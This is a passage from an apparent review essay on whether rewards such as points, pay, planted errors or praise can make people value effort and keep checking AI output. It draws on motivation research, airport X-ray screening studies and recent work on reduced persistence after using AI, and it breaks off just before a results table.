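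Researchers also disagreed about rewards for doing well. In *Effects of reward on intrinsic motivation*, a reply to the 1999 meta-analysis, Eisenberger et al. (1999) argued that a reward's effect depends on what people have to achieve to get it. Rewards for meeting a vague standard made people less likely to choose the task later, rewards for meeting a definite standard did not, and rewards for doing better than others made them more likely to choose it. Their explanation is that a reward for doing very little makes a task seem trivial, while a reward for achieving something specific and difficult makes it seem important. This would count against paying the employee just for opening the report. Learned industriousness gives another reason not to, since rewarding low effort makes low effort more attractive.

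Eisenberger and his co-authors also reported that rewards make people feel more self-determined. In their rejoinder, *The undermining effect is a reality after all*, Deci, Koestner and Ryan replied that this finding confuses having control over a reward with feeling self-determined. People control a reward if their actions determine whether they get it, but they can still feel that the reward is making them act. The employee could fully control how many points she earns and still feel that the points are the reason she checks. They accept only one new finding as reliable. Across six studies, people who expected somebody to judge their work by high standards were more motivated afterwards if they got a reward than if they didn't. So adding a reward might do less harm if the company already audits its employees' checks strictly than if it has no audit.

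### A newer synthesis

*Intrinsic motivation and extrinsic incentives jointly predict performance* (2014) counts nine earlier meta-analyses in this debate. In *When do extrinsic rewards undermine intrinsic motivation?*, Lehtivuori (2023) repeated the analysis with 142 randomised experiments and got results close to those from 1999. The table compares the effect sizes (d) from the two analyses. A negative number means that people who had received the reward later chose the task less, or said they found it less interesting.

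| Reward for | Later choice, 1999 | Later choice, 2023 | Reported interest, 1999 | Reported interest, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doing the task | −0.40 | −0.42 | −0.15 | −0.16 |
| Completing the task | −0.36 | −0.48 | −0.17 | Not significant |
| Doing the task well | −0.28 | −0.24 | Not significant | 0.11 |
| Praise (positive feedback) | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.31 | 0.26 |

Both analyses include many of the same experiments, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. Lehtivuori also included only published articles, which may have exaggerated the effects because journals have tended to prefer significant results. But the main pattern is probably real. Tangible rewards have a larger effect on what people later choose to do than on what they say about the task, so a company that only surveyed its staff could miss the loss of interest.

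Lehtivuori also combined 42 samples of people at work and found no overall relation between rewards and intrinsic motivation. Performance pay had a correlation of 0.05 with intrinsic motivation, which is indistinguishable from zero, and the results varied greatly between samples. Where employees felt that performance pay was meant more to control them than to inform them, the correlation was −0.10. Praise and basic salary each had a correlation of 0.19. These studies were observational, so they can't show what caused the differences. For example, people who enjoy their work may get more praise because they do it better. Most performance pay also continues indefinitely, while the laboratory experiments measured what happened after the rewards had stopped. The workplace figures are therefore somewhat reassuring only for a company that plans to keep paying for checks.

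*A Meta-Analysis of Gamification's Impact on Student Motivation in K-12 Education* (2025) found higher intrinsic motivation with gamification, the use of game features such as points and levels in other activities. The effect was large but uncertain (0.64, 95% confidence interval 0.24 to 1.04), and it ranged from 0.31 in primary schools to 1.02 in secondary schools. This doesn't show that points are harmless, because gamified lessons usually also give students feedback and challenges, either of which could raise motivation by itself. Students who like a lesson with points might also stop studying when the points are removed.

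### How both effects can be true

Overjustification concerns interest in a particular task, while learned industriousness concerns the value of effort in general. A reward could reduce the first and increase the second. The employee's check was worth −0.2 to her when its only benefit was the chance of catching an error. Suppose that she also finds engineering mildly interesting, and that this is worth 0.25 to her each time:

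0.04 × 10 + 0.25 − 0.6 = 0.05

She checks her summaries. The company then pays her for each careful check, and after some months it stops. The pay has raised the value she puts on effort from 0 to 0.1 but has reduced the value of her interest from 0.25 to 0.05:

0.04 × 10 + 0.05 + 0.1 − 0.6 = −0.05

She now skips the check, although she values effort more than before. Proofreading a letter, which she wasn't paid to do, has become 0.1 more attractive to her. The reward therefore appears to have worked or backfired depending on whether we look only at her proofreading or only at her checking.

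Clay and colleagues used sums as their test for this reason, but their experiments don't show that both effects occur. To show that, they would also have needed to offer participants more of the memory task without pay and find that the same people avoided it but still chose harder sums.

A colleague who finds reports tedious has no interest in them to lose. Her check is worth −0.2 at first and −0.1 after the same training, so she is closer to checking but still skips it. This fits Cameron, Banko and Pierce's finding that rewards make people more likely to choose dull tasks later. The same scheme could therefore encourage checking among employees who dislike it and discourage it among those who already do it willingly. If eight of the 70 claims handlers who skip the check started doing it and eight of the 30 who do it stopped, the company would have paid for rewards without increasing the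 number of people who check. It could reduce this risk by offering the reward only to people who rarely check, but the others might well resent that.

### When the trained task is the one that matters

Rewarding users for checking AI output may reduce their interest in checking, the same activity whose effort they should come to value. An AI tool can't easily avoid this overjustification effect by switching to a different task.

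The overjustification experiments tested people on the same task they were rewarded for, so the results already combine any loss of interest with any gain in the value of effort. If the rewards did make effort more valuable, the negative effects in the table are what remained after that gain. This is discouraging, but most of the experiments rewarded people for doing or completing a task, whether or not it took much effort. Rewards for hard work might make effort valuable enough to offset the lost interest. The learned industriousness experiments were designed to look for effects on other tasks, so only their exploratory results help to settle this.

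Some kinds of reward don't reduce interest in the task, but they are unsuited to learned industriousness, which requires rewards to follow effort regularly. In Lehtivuori's analysis, unexpected rewards had almost no effect on later choice (−0.04), and rewards given regardless of what people did had no significant effect (0.10). But users would soon expect points that regularly followed a careful check, and points given regardless of effort wouldn't teach them to associate effort with reward. Praise looks more promising, since it can depend on what people did and still increase their interest. However, the evidence is mainly about praise from people, and a message that appears after every check may soon stop feeling like a compliment.

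It might help if the tool rewarded several forms of checking, on topics from repair costs to contract law. As with the students who wrote better essays after mixed practice, this variety may make effort more valuable in general. Users would also keep encountering kinds of checks that had never earned them a reward, so their situation would be more like an experiment in which the test task is separate from the rewarded one.

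Whether this works depends on what users think they are being rewarded for. The employee may see comparing repair costs and reading a contract as different activities. But if she sees both as "checking the AI for points", she could lose interest in every form of checking, and variety would only have spread that loss. Showing all her points in one total might encourage her to see the tasks this way.

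The company could instead reward effort on a different task, such as solving practice cases without AI, and hope that she becomes more willing to check summaries. This removes most of the risk that the reward will reduce her interest in checking (overjustification), but it depends on the effect of the training carrying over to a very different task (far transfer), for which there is little evidence.

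An experiment could reward some users for one form of checking and others for several, and give a third group no rewards. After the rewards stopped, researchers would count how often users did the rewarded forms and how often they did a new one. If only the new form increased, a tool would have to keep presenting users with unfamiliar checks. If both increased, overjustification would be less of a problem for checking than the laboratory results suggest.

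### Paying students to know what they know

Another possible way around the problem is to change what people are rewarded for. Liu, Kent and Briscoe (2025), in *Monitoring-Based Rewards Enhance Both Learning Performance and Metacognitive Monitoring Accuracy*, paid students according to how well they predicted their own memory. In their first experiment, 211 undergraduates in China saw 40 named pictures of Chinese medicines for ten seconds each, then returned a day later to recall the names. One group only studied the pictures. A second also predicted, for each picture, whether they would remember the name. Neither earned a bonus. A third made no predictions and earned 2 yuan for each name they recalled.

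The fourth group made predictions and earned a bonus that depended on both the prediction and the result:

| Prediction | Remembered the name | Forgot the name |
|---|---|---|
| "I will remember it" | 2 yuan | 0 |
| "I will not remember it" | 0.5 yuan | 1 yuan |

If a student has a 70% chance of remembering a name, predicting that she will remember it earns her an average of 0.7 × 2 = 1.40 yuan, while predicting that she will forget it earns her 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 1 = 0.65 yuan. If her chance is only 20%, predicting that she will remember earns 0.40 yuan and predicting that she will forget earns 0.90. The two predictions earn the same amount at 40%. She therefore earns the most by learning as many names as she can and predicting realistically which of them she will forget.

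The scheme has a loophole. Liu and colleagues paid less for correctly predicted forgetting to discourage students from skipping the pictures. But a student who predicted she would forget everything, and then recalled nothing, would have earned 40 yuan, more than the group's average bonus of 33.53 yuan. Few students can have done this, because the group recalled more names than any other.

The students who earned money for good predictions recalled 17.3 of the 40 names on average. Those who made predictions without a bonus recalled 14.0, those paid for each name 13.1, and those who only studied 11.8. Paying for each name made no detectable difference to recall compared with paying no bonus, but it did make students more anxious. Their average anxiety rating was 5.4 out of 9, compared with 4.0 to 4.3 in the other three groups.

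After the test, the students rated how willing they were to learn another 40 names without a bonus. Those paid for each name averaged 3.5 out of 9. Those paid for good predictions averaged about 4.7, close to the two groups that had received no bonus (about 4.8 and 5.2). Paying for each name appeared to reduce willingness, as research on overjustification would predict, but paying for good predictions did not.

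The second experiment took place in a high school, where 240 students had up to 30 minutes to study ten mathematical theorems at their own pace. The next day they applied the theorems to ten new problems. The groups and bonus schemes followed the same plan as before. Students paid for good predictions solved an average of 5.9 problems, compared with about 5.0 in each of the two groups without a bonus and 4.3 in the group paid for correct answers. Willingness to do a similar task without pay was 5.0 among students paid for good predictions, 4.8 and 5.0 in the groups without a bonus, and 3.8 among those paid for correct answers.

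The bonus also made predictions more accurate in both experiments. Students without it were hardly better than chance at predicting which items they would remember. The correlation between prediction and result for the paid students was 0.32 in the first experiment and 0.38 in the second, so they still made many mistakes.

Liu and colleagues did not equalise the total rewards. In the first experiment, the prediction bonus averaged 33.53 yuan and performance pay averaged 22.61. In the second, the averages were 11.33 and 9.57. (At 2 yuan per name and an average of 13.1 names, performance pay should have averaged about 26 yuan in the first experiment, so one of the reported figures may be wrong.) Students offered the prediction bonus may have studied harder because they stood to earn more, and people who feel well paid may be happier to volunteer. The students paid for performance also made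 no predictions. A fair comparison would need a group that made predictions but earned money only for correct answers, so that the two groups differed only in what earned the bonus.

Another weakness of the second experiment is that each group was a whole school class, so a good teacher or a bad-tempered class could have produced the differences. The classes had similar mid-term grades, which reduces this concern, but they could still have differed in their enthusiasm for extra mathematics.

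The measure of willingness is also weak, because it was a single rating and Liu and colleagues do not report whether anyone went on to learn more names or theorems. Even if the rating is accurate, it shows only that the prediction bonus avoided the harm that performance pay seemed to do. Students who received the prediction bonus were no more willing to continue than students who had never received a bonus. If they had come to value the effort, they would probably have been more willing. On the scale used for the employee, the prediction bonus might have left her interest at 0.25 without adding any effort value.

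Judging one's own memory also differs from judging an AI system's work. A student can predict what she will remember just by thinking about it, but the employee has to open the report to tell whether a figure is right. If the employee earned money for predicting which summaries were correct, she could say "correct" every time and be right about 95% of the time without opening any reports. The study makes it plausible that a reward for good judgement would damage interest less than a reward for results, but neither experiment tested whether such a reward could get people to look at the evidence.

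## What a tool should reward: effort, caught errors or good judgement

Paying students for good predictions seemed to do less harm than paying them for correct answers, so the effect of a reward depends on what it is for. According to learned industriousness, the insurance company should reward the employee's effort. But the company values her effort only as a way to get correct summaries. Its software also can't measure effort directly. Clay and colleagues used a cardiac measure in their laboratory, but few claims handlers would agree to heart monitoring at work. An ordinary program can record clicks, how long a page stays open and which sources a user has opened, but a user can produce all of these without thinking.

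### Four users and two ways to score them

Suppose four users each receive the same 100 AI answers, 5 of which are wrong, and accept or reject each one. Rejecting a wrong answer counts as catching an error, and rejecting a right one counts as a false alarm.

The careful user opens every source, catches 4 errors and raises 2 false alarms. The clicker opens every source without reading any and accepts every answer. The rejecter opens nothing and rejects every answer, so she catches all 5 errors but raises 95 false alarms. The selective user checks only 20 answers, catches 4 errors and raises 1 false alarm. The table shows what each would score if the tool gave 1 point per opened source, or if it gave 10 points per caught error and deducted 2 per false alarm.

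| User | Sources opened | Errors caught | False alarms | Points for opening sources | Points for results |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 100 | 4 | 2 | 100 | 36 |
| Clicker | 100 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| Rejecter | 0 | 5 | 95 | 0 | −140 |
| Selective | 20 | 4 | 1 | 20 | 38 |

When the tool rewards users for opening sources, reading them earns nothing extra. If a point is worth 1 to the user and the effort of a proper check subtracts 0.6, as it does for the employee, the careful user nets 40 and the clicker nearly 100. The careful user would learn to stop reading. The selective user would learn to open the other 80 sources, although she has already caught as many errors as the careful user.

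Points for results separate the users better, but only because of the penalty. Without it, the rejecter would come first with 50 points. The size of the penalty also determines how likely an answer must be to be wrong before rejecting it earns points on average. If that probability is p, rejecting the answer earns points on average when 10p is greater than 2(1 − p), which is true when p is above one in six. If the system got worse and 20 answers in 100 were wrong, the rejecter would earn 200 − 160 = 40 points without opening any sources.

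Subtracting effort leaves the careful user with 36 − 60 = −24 and the selective user with 38 − 12 = 26. Users who earn points for results would therefore learn to check less and choose better. That is good for the company if the selective user knew where to look. She probably did, because 20 answers picked at random would include at least four of the five wrong ones only about 0.5% of the time.

### Measuring whether somebody has checked

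The clicker shows how a log can overstate checking, but a log can also understate it. In *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes*, Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues (2026) surveyed a representative sample of 1,503 people in the United States. Many said they checked AI output, for example by comparing it with other online resources. They may have overstated how much they check, but if a user looks for the answer in another browser tab, a tool that counts clicks on its own links will record nothing. Giving points for those links could draw her away from a better source. Time is no more reliable. A tool that measures it would record an hour of checking for an employee who leaves a report open over lunch and almost none for an expert who spots an impossible repair cost in ten seconds.

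Gan and Gan (2026), in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, argue that requiring people to click does not establish that they have learned to find errors. They measure that ability with signal detection, which compares how often someone rejects wrong work with how often she rejects correct work. The usual formula is

d′ = z(share of errors caught) − z(share of correct work rejected)

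where z converts a percentage into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, so that z of 50% is 0 and z of 84% is about 1. In an illustrative model, Gan and Gan consider staff who have come to depend on an automated checker that then fails. These staff catch 21.5% of errors if they reject 5% of correct work, and 50.6% if they reject 20% of it. From these figures, d′ is about 0.86 in both cases. They catch more than twice as many errors by becoming more suspicious, without becoming any better at telling right from wrong. Among the four users, the clicker and the rejecter show no such ability at all, because each treats right and wrong answers alike. Yet a company that counted only caught errors would rank the rejecter first.

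Some regulators measure practice and ability separately. As Gan and Gan describe, a licensed reactor operator in the United States must work at least seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts every quarter to keep active status, and must also pass an operating test every year. The insurance company could count checks and occasionally test whether they find errors.

### Effort without results, and results without effort

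A reward for caught errors depends only loosely on effort. The careful user puts the same work into checking all 100 answers, but only 4 of her checks earn points, which is too few to make her value effort much more. The selective user earns slightly more for a fifth of the work, and an error spotted at a glance earns as much as one that takes an hour to find, so the scheme also rewards low effort. Rewarding caught errors could therefore produce efficient checkers who dislike the effort as much as before. The company might be satisfied with that while it keeps rewarding them, but it shouldn't expect them to continue checking once the rewards stop.

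Rewarding all effort creates the opposite problem. To copy the careful user, the selective user would have to do 80 more checks. At twenty minutes each, these would take almost 27 hours, catch no further errors and add a false alarm. The experiment with coloured words showed that people can learn to exert effort where it brings no benefit. More checking also gives users more chances to reject correct advice, and a user who earns points for looking diligent may feel she ought to find something to object to.

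The company could instead reward careful checks of answers that are worth checking, whether or not they turn out to be wrong. Suppose that the selective user's 20 answers were summaries with repair costs, 4 of which were wrong, and that only 1 of the other 80 was wrong. If a check catches 80% of errors, checking a summary with repair costs is worth

0.20 × 0.8 × 10 − 0.6 = 1.0

to her, while checking any other summary is worth

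0.0125 × 0.8 × 10 − 0.6 = −0.5

Each check of the other summaries is worth −0.1 even to the company, which gains 50 from a caught error. The company could give 2 points for each careful check of a summary with repair costs and nothing for other checks. The careful and selective users would then each earn 40 points, and the clicker and rejecter would earn none. The careful user could skip the other 80 checks without losing points. Every useful check would earn a reward, so reward would follow effort much more regularly than if the company rewarded only caught errors.

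Such a scheme requires the company to know in advance where errors are likely, and it will miss errors that appear somewhere new unless people also check a few answers at random. The company also needs evidence that a check was careful, since otherwise the clicker earns 40 points too. Users may learn that repair costs are worth checking without coming to value effort. But that lesson would still be true after the points stopped, unlike the lesson that opening sources earns points.

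### Points for effort in a children's game

In *Brain Points*, O'Rourke, Haimovitz and colleagues (2014) rewarded effort in Refraction, an online game in which children split laser beams to make fractions. They chose four signs of productive work: trying two new moves in a row with different pieces, clearing the board to start over, making a required fraction for the first time, and making ten distinct moves. A child who showed two of these signs earned five "brain points", and the count then reset. Requiring two signs made it harder to collect points by repeating the same moves. In the control version, children earned five points for each level they completed.

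The researchers randomly assigned new players to the two versions and analysed 7,500 from each. Children who could earn brain points played for a median of 118 seconds, compared with 89 in the control version. They also showed the rewarded behaviours 2.49 times a minute, compared with 2.18. Chance is an unlikely explanation with so many children, but both effects were very small compared with the differences between individual children (r = 0.07).

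After 30 minutes, the game presented an unusually hard puzzle that earned no points in either version. O'Rourke and colleagues wanted to see whether the extra effort would carry over to it, and found no sign that it did. The 281 children who reached it in the brain-points version spent no longer on it than the 248 in the control version and showed no more of the rewarded behaviours. In the brain-points version 11% solved it, compared with 18% in the control version, probably because brain points had kept more weak players in the game. Among children who reached the puzzle after completing the first two topics, 49% were struggling in the brain-points version and 37% in the control version. Anyone who plays for half an hour may also be unusually persistent already. Children in the brain-points version played for longer after the puzzle, but that difference could be chance (P = 0.088), and by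 then they were earning points again.

The two versions differed in more than their points. The brain-points version opened with an animation telling children that hard work makes the brain stronger, and it praised their effort after each level. A follow-up with 25,000 children, also called *Brain Points* (2016), compared five versions to separate these influences. The animation caused many children to quit. Points for the chosen behaviours encouraged persistence, but points awarded at random did not. This is good evidence that the reward has to depend on the behaviour, but much weaker evidence that the children came to value effort, because they could still earn points while they persisted.

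The 2014 study also could not measure how much children learned. A study of checking would have the same gap if it counted the sources users opened but not the errors they caught. Some of the game's design also suits teaching better than checking. When a child solved a level too easily to earn brain points, the game displayed an apology for not giving her a chance to struggle. That makes sense if struggling helps children learn, but an employee who finds an error quickly has done what the company wants.

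### Artificial threats in airport X-rays

Airport screeners check thousands of bags that contain no bomb, and people are more likely to miss things that rarely appear. Many airports therefore use threat image projection, in which a computer inserts pictures of weapons into X-ray images of passengers' bags. A screener who suspects a weapon presses a button and learns immediately whether the computer put it there. If it did, she examines the bag again without the picture. The system gives screeners regular practice, and supervisors can see how many of the inserted weapons each screener found.

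*Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025) examined about 1.2 million threats that a computer inserted into images seen by 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. Inserted threats appeared in 2.9% of images. The study compared screeners' detection rates for these threats with the results of 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to get real prohibited items through security. Screeners with a detection rate one standard deviation higher had almost 50% higher odds of passing a covert test. Detection of inserted threats therefore reflected some ability to find real ones, although the inserted threats were easier to find than the smuggled items, 79% of which the screeners detected.

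Judging one person takes many inserted threats. Buser and colleagues found that about 100 per screener were enough for a rough comparison (a reliability of 0.7), as long as the threats were hard enough to find. They recommend a reliability of at least 0.8 when a score has consequences for the individual, which took 214 threats on average. If the insurance company planted errors in 3% of summaries, an employee who handled thirty summaries a day would see about 18 of these errors in a month. If claims handlers differ from each other about as much as the screeners did, her monthly score would have a reliability of about 0.3, so luck would account for about 70% of the differences between employees' scores. A monthly ranking would therefore be unfair, and it would take about a year to collect a score reliable enough to affect her pay.

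Screeners may also learn to notice that an image has been inserted instead of learning to recognise the weapon. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (2022), 51 screeners rated a sample of 600 images. They judged that 34% had visible flaws or showed an implausible scene, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. The figure was 65% for threats inserted among loose items in a tray and 8% for those inserted into bags. At the airport Buser and colleagues studied, detection rates rose over the four years, but the data could not show whether screeners had become better at finding weapons or more familiar with the pictures.

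Neither study compared airports with and without inserted threats, so they don't show that the practice improves detection, let alone that screeners come to enjoy looking. Buser and colleagues also had no usable data on false alarms. They warn that a screener may take feedback that there is no artificial threat to mean that the bag is safe. An employee could make the same mistake if a tool told her that a summary contained no planted error.

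### Planting errors in AI answers

Planted errors would change the employee's decision even if she never came to value effort. If 5% of summaries are wrong and the company plants errors in another 3%, then 8% contain an error. If catching a planted error matters as much to her as catching a real one, a check is worth

0.08 × 0.8 × 10 − 0.6 = 0.04

She now checks, and finds real errors as well as planted ones. But catching a planted error may matter less to her because it could never have reached a customer, so the company might have to add praise or points. She would also still find nothing in about 94% of her checks, so the value she puts on effort would hardly grow. If the planting stopped, the check would be worth −0.2 again and she would have no reason to continue, so the company would probably have to keep planting errors indefinitely, as airports do. Before each summary was sent, the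 software would also have to restore the correct text wherever she had missed a planted error.

*EduPanel* (2026) gives an idea of how well experts find such errors. It tested a system in which three AI agents rate teaching videos. The researchers planted some errors in the system's output and asked experts how far they agreed with it. The experts caught 44% of the planted errors and wrongly objected to 10% of the correct output. If a user did equally well with 100 answers of which 5 were wrong, they would catch 2.2 errors and raise 9.5 false alarms on average. About four in five of their objections would be mistaken, and they would earn 22 − 19 = 3 points under the scheme that rewards results, compared with the careful user's 36.

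Judging a teaching video is partly a matter of taste, so checking a figure against a report should produce fewer false alarms. Still, the result suggests that rewarding people for checking more could do about as much harm as good if they check poorly. The experts also often noticed a problem without acting on it. They revised their own ratings in 21% of cases where the system's output contained a planted error and in 17% where it was correct. A company that only asked employees whether they agreed with a summary might therefore overestimate how often they would correct it.

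A planted error also tests only whether someone can catch that kind of error. Similarly, Gan and Gan tie their measure of ability to a specified detection task because different tasks can require different abilities. An employee who gets very good at spotting altered figures may still miss that a summary has left out the engineer's main warning. If the company always planted altered figures, it would train her to neglect omissions.

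### Paying people to judge AI advice well

Some experiments have paid people for accurate decisions when AI advice was available, which rewards good judgement however they reach it. *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) describes the effect of incentives in this setting as largely unexplored, and the results so far conflict.

*Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) offered human raters a bonus equal to their hourly pay if they completed at least six ratings and got at least 80% of them right. The bonus did not raise overall accuracy, with or without AI assistance, and it did not appear to reduce overreliance, although earlier research had found that larger incentives did. It seemed to help unassisted raters with harder examples, but the effect was only just statistically significant (P = 0.049). The form of the bonus may explain part of this. A rater who completed the minimum of six ratings would need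 five correct answers. Someone who is right 70% of the time would have a 42% chance of achieving this, and someone who is right 85% of the time would have a 78% chance, so luck would play a large part in who got the bonus. A rater who had already made two mistakes would have to complete at least ten ratings to earn it.

In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), by contrast, participants with money at stake asked for AI advice less often and gave more correct answers when it was available. They were still less willing than people without access to AI to admit they didn't know. Asking for less advice is also different from checking it. The employee could reduce her overreliance by writing her own summaries, but then the company wouldn't save the time it had hoped to.

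Payment may work better when something also prompts people to reconsider. *When Thinking Pays Off* cites a study in which people who were paid and prompted to consider their peers' responses made more accurate judgements than people who were only paid. A tool might similarly show an employee which summaries her colleagues had questioned. None of these findings shows what people do after the money stops, so they are evidence about whether payment can improve judgement, not about whether people come to value the effort.

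### Gaming, monitoring and consent

Screeners at an Italian airport behaved like the rejecter. In 2013, the security company there began to impose unpaid extra hours or lower pay on screeners who found fewer than 80% of inserted threats in a month. Around the same time, the inserted pictures began to include ordinary things such as nail files. Many screeners began pressing the button for nearly every container, which protected their scores but held up the queue. They said it also helped them look for real threats, because watching for so many harmless objects could make them forget about a knife. The company withdrew the punishments after protests, but the habit remained. A penalty for false alarms might have prevented this, although it might also have discouraged screeners from reporting real doubts.

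Records of checking can damage trust even when nobody manipulates them. Boston College's profile *Curtis Chan* describes how American airport security workers reacted after the authorities installed cameras to investigate missing luggage. Chan and Michel Anteby interviewed 89 workers and managers. The workers believed that managers used the cameras to look for minor misbehaviour, such as reading a newspaper, and that nobody noticed the good things they did. They took longer breaks and avoided their supervisors, and managers responded with more monitoring. If the insurance company used its log to find people who skip checks, employees might open reports only so that the log shows it, or do their summaries in a program the company can't see. Chan suggests that managers explain the purpose of monitoring, and says it helps if one real purpose is to develop workers' abilities.

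Learned industriousness raises a further problem, because the company would be trying to change what its employees value, in a way that outlasts the rewards and spreads to work that never earned any. An employee who agrees to collect points for checking summaries may not want to become someone who works harder at everything. It seems reasonable to ask her first. Teachers, parents and managers shape people's motives all the time, usually without asking, but the company would be doing so deliberately and largely for its own benefit, since a caught error is worth 50 to it and only 10 to her. She might also end up doing checks that aren't worth her time.

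Asking an employee for informed consent makes the scheme easier to game. Participants in the laboratory experiment by Clay and colleagues did not know what determined their payments, and O'Rourke and colleagues deliberately avoided making their point system too transparent. An employee can't consent to a rule she doesn't know about, but if she knows that scrolling through a report earns points, she can scroll without reading. Planted errors reduce this conflict. The screeners in the study by Buser and colleagues knew that inserted threats measured their performance, but not which bags contained them. The insurance company could tell employees that it plants errors, how it uses the scores and that it hopes the practice will make them more willing to check. It could keep secret only which summaries contain the errors.

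It is uncertain whether the training would still work on people who know its purpose. Some might adopt the aim as their own, but others might feel that the company was trying to control them and become less interested in checking. Employees' agreement to the training would also mean little if they feared losing their jobs for refusing. The company would have to let them do the same work without the points, and ignore refusals when deciding pay and promotions.

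## What everyday AI use teaches people about effort

Even if the insurance company drops all its staff training schemes, its employees will keep learning about effort from using the AI system. Each time the employee asks for a summary, she learns what a little effort gets her, and if she checks it, she also learns what more effort adds.

### What a reliable tool rewards

She types one sentence and has a good summary in seconds, so low effort is rewarded almost every time, whereas a check is rewarded about 4 times in 100. According to the theory of learned industriousness, this should make low effort more attractive to her and, through extinction, gradually reduce any value she puts on high effort. She can also always see the button that forwards the summary, an effortless alternative to checking. These conditions predict that the more she uses an accurate system, the less willing she will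 be to check it.

The theories differ on how far the change should spread. If learned industriousness is right, low effort becomes more attractive in general, so she should also put less effort into letters she writes without AI. In the model by Lieder and colleagues, people learn which situations reward effort, so she would learn only that effort adds little to work AI has already done, and she could work as hard as ever on everything else. Studies of people who lose access to AI can help decide between these predictions.

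She may also come to underestimate how often the AI is wrong, because if she doesn't check, she hears only about the errors that other people report. Suppose 10% of summaries are wrong, so a check is worth 0.2 to her. If she hears about one in five of the errors she forwards, the system will seem wrong only 2% of the time, and a check will seem to be worth 0.02 × 0.8 × 10 − 0.6 = −0.44. She will then skip checks that are worth doing by her own standards, and because she skips them, she won't discover her mistake. *A metacognitive approach to learning and performance in human-AI interaction* proposes a similar cycle, in which people mistake fluent success with AI for their own competence, grow more confident and rely on AI more.

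### The case against frictionless AI

In *Against frictionless AI*, Zohar, Bloom and Inzlicht (2026) argue that AI threatens people's motivation by making things too easy. They define friction as difficulty in pursuing a goal, often accompanied by frustration and corrective feedback. In their view, moderate friction helps people learn and gives their work meaning, while too much overwhelms them. They compare AI users to people who take a chairlift up a mountain and miss what hikers gain from the climb.

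They anticipate the objection that washing machines also save effort, and reply that those machines remove needless friction, meaning tedious or insurmountable obstacles that teach people little. They argue that AI also removes useful friction, because someone working with a chatbot can get from an idea to a finished product without thinking hard or questioning the output. They fear a vicious cycle in which AI replaces effort in some area of life, people lose the motivation that effort gave them there, and they then depend on AI even more.

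The article is a commentary with no new data. Its claim about learning has the best support, since research on "desirable difficulties" has found that people remember material better when they have struggled to recall and reorganise it. Some evidence also supports its claim about meaning. In one study Zohar and colleagues cite, people wanted as much money for their own mediocre writing as for more polished AI-written text. They cite a single preprint for the claim that AI users acquire fewer skills and do worse without AI.

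The vicious cycle is a conjecture. Zohar and colleagues base it partly on Eisenberger's 1992 review, which they take to show that people learn to value work when they are rewarded for the process and not the product. But most of Eisenberger's experiments rewarded people for succeeding at hard tasks, so they rewarded the product too, and no participant had a machine that could do the work. Zohar and colleagues' claim that AI differs in kind from earlier labour-saving technology is also an opinion, though a reasonable one.

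Useful friction is also hard to tell from needless friction in advance, because friction counts as useful only if people turn out to benefit from it. Comparing repair costs with a report is how the employee catches wrong figures, but it might well count as needless because it is tedious and teaches her little. Zohar and colleagues are concerned with what effort does for the person who makes it, while the company wants correct summaries. Zohar and colleagues also think that people late in their careers, who have already learned to persevere, can safely use AI to save time. An experienced claims handler may have nothing left to learn from checking, but a summary she forwards unread is as likely to be wrong as one a trainee forwards unread.

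### What workers report about their own thinking

In *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking*, Lee, Sarkar and colleagues (2025) surveyed 319 people who used generative AI at work at least weekly. Each participant described three tasks they had used it for, giving 936 usable examples. For each example, they said whether they had thought critically and whether AI had made various kinds of thinking more or less effortful. They reported thinking critically in 59% of the examples, and said that thinking took less effort overall with AI than without it.

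Participants were less likely to report critical thinking when they had more confidence in AI's ability to do the task, and more likely when they had more confidence in their own. The analysis adjusted for the type of task and the participants' age, occupation, general trust in AI and tendency to reflect on their work. The associations fit the prediction that people stop checking a tool they have found reliable.

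Participants also counted activities such as writing a better prompt as critical thinking, so the 59% is not a rate of checking. In their written answers, 114 of the 319 described comparing AI output with outside sources, and 23 described examining the sources the AI had cited. Others may have done so without mentioning it. Those who had not thought critically gave reasons such as time pressure, a belief that it wasn't part of their job, and too little knowledge of the subject to improve the answer. Some relied on AI for routine or low-stakes work, as the expected value of control would predict.

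Before asking their questions, Lee and colleagues showed participants examples of critical thinking, such as verifying a piece of code. This made the questions clearer but may also have encouraged people to say they had thought critically. A bigger limitation is that the survey asked people only once, so it can't show that using AI made anyone less critical. People may be confident in AI precisely when they use it for tasks it does well.

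### Moving from AI-assisted to unaided work

Suqing Wu, Yukun Liu and three co-authors tested whether people's motivation changed within a single session. Their article, *Research: Gen AI Makes People More Productive—and Less Motivated* (2025), summarises four studies with more than 3,500 participants. People did ordinary office tasks such as drafting emails, brainstorming and writing Facebook posts. Some used ChatGPT for a first task and then did a second without it, while others did both unaided (Braun, 2025, *AI can immediately boost worker productivity*).

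Work done with AI was often better. Performance reviews, for example, were longer, more analytical and more helpful in tone. But when people who had used AI moved on to a different task without it, their intrinsic motivation fell by an average of 11% and boredom rose by 20%. Both stayed fairly steady among people who never used AI. If motivation were rated from 1 to 7, an 11% drop would take someone from 5 to about 4.5.

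An average fall doesn't by itself show that AI users ended up less motivated than everyone else. If AI had made the first task more enjoyable, some of the fall would be a return to normal. The results also describe how people felt, and bored employees may still do their jobs properly.

Participants' motivation fell when they went back to working alone, and the contrast with using AI seems to explain this better than a loss of control. After getting a polished email with almost no effort, people may find it tedious to write the next one from scratch. Suqing Wu's team suggest that AI makes people feel less in control of their work, which weakens their connection to it, but participants' sense of control recovered when they went back to working alone. A claims handler who has just received a summary in seconds could also find a twenty-minute check tedious, but nobody in these studies had to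 check anything.

### Three experiments on giving up

The strongest evidence on persistence comes from Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*. They recruited 1,222 Americans online for three randomised experiments. In the first, participants worked through 12 fraction problems. Some had an AI assistant in a sidebar. It already had the solution to each problem, so they could type "answer?" and copy the reply. The assistant then disappeared without warning, and everybody did three more problems alone. Participants could skip any problem, and their pay did not depend on their answers.

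The second experiment repeated this with 11 practice problems and an initial test. The third used five practice reading comprehension questions in the style of an American college entrance exam. The table shows how people did on the last three problems, which everyone did without AI.

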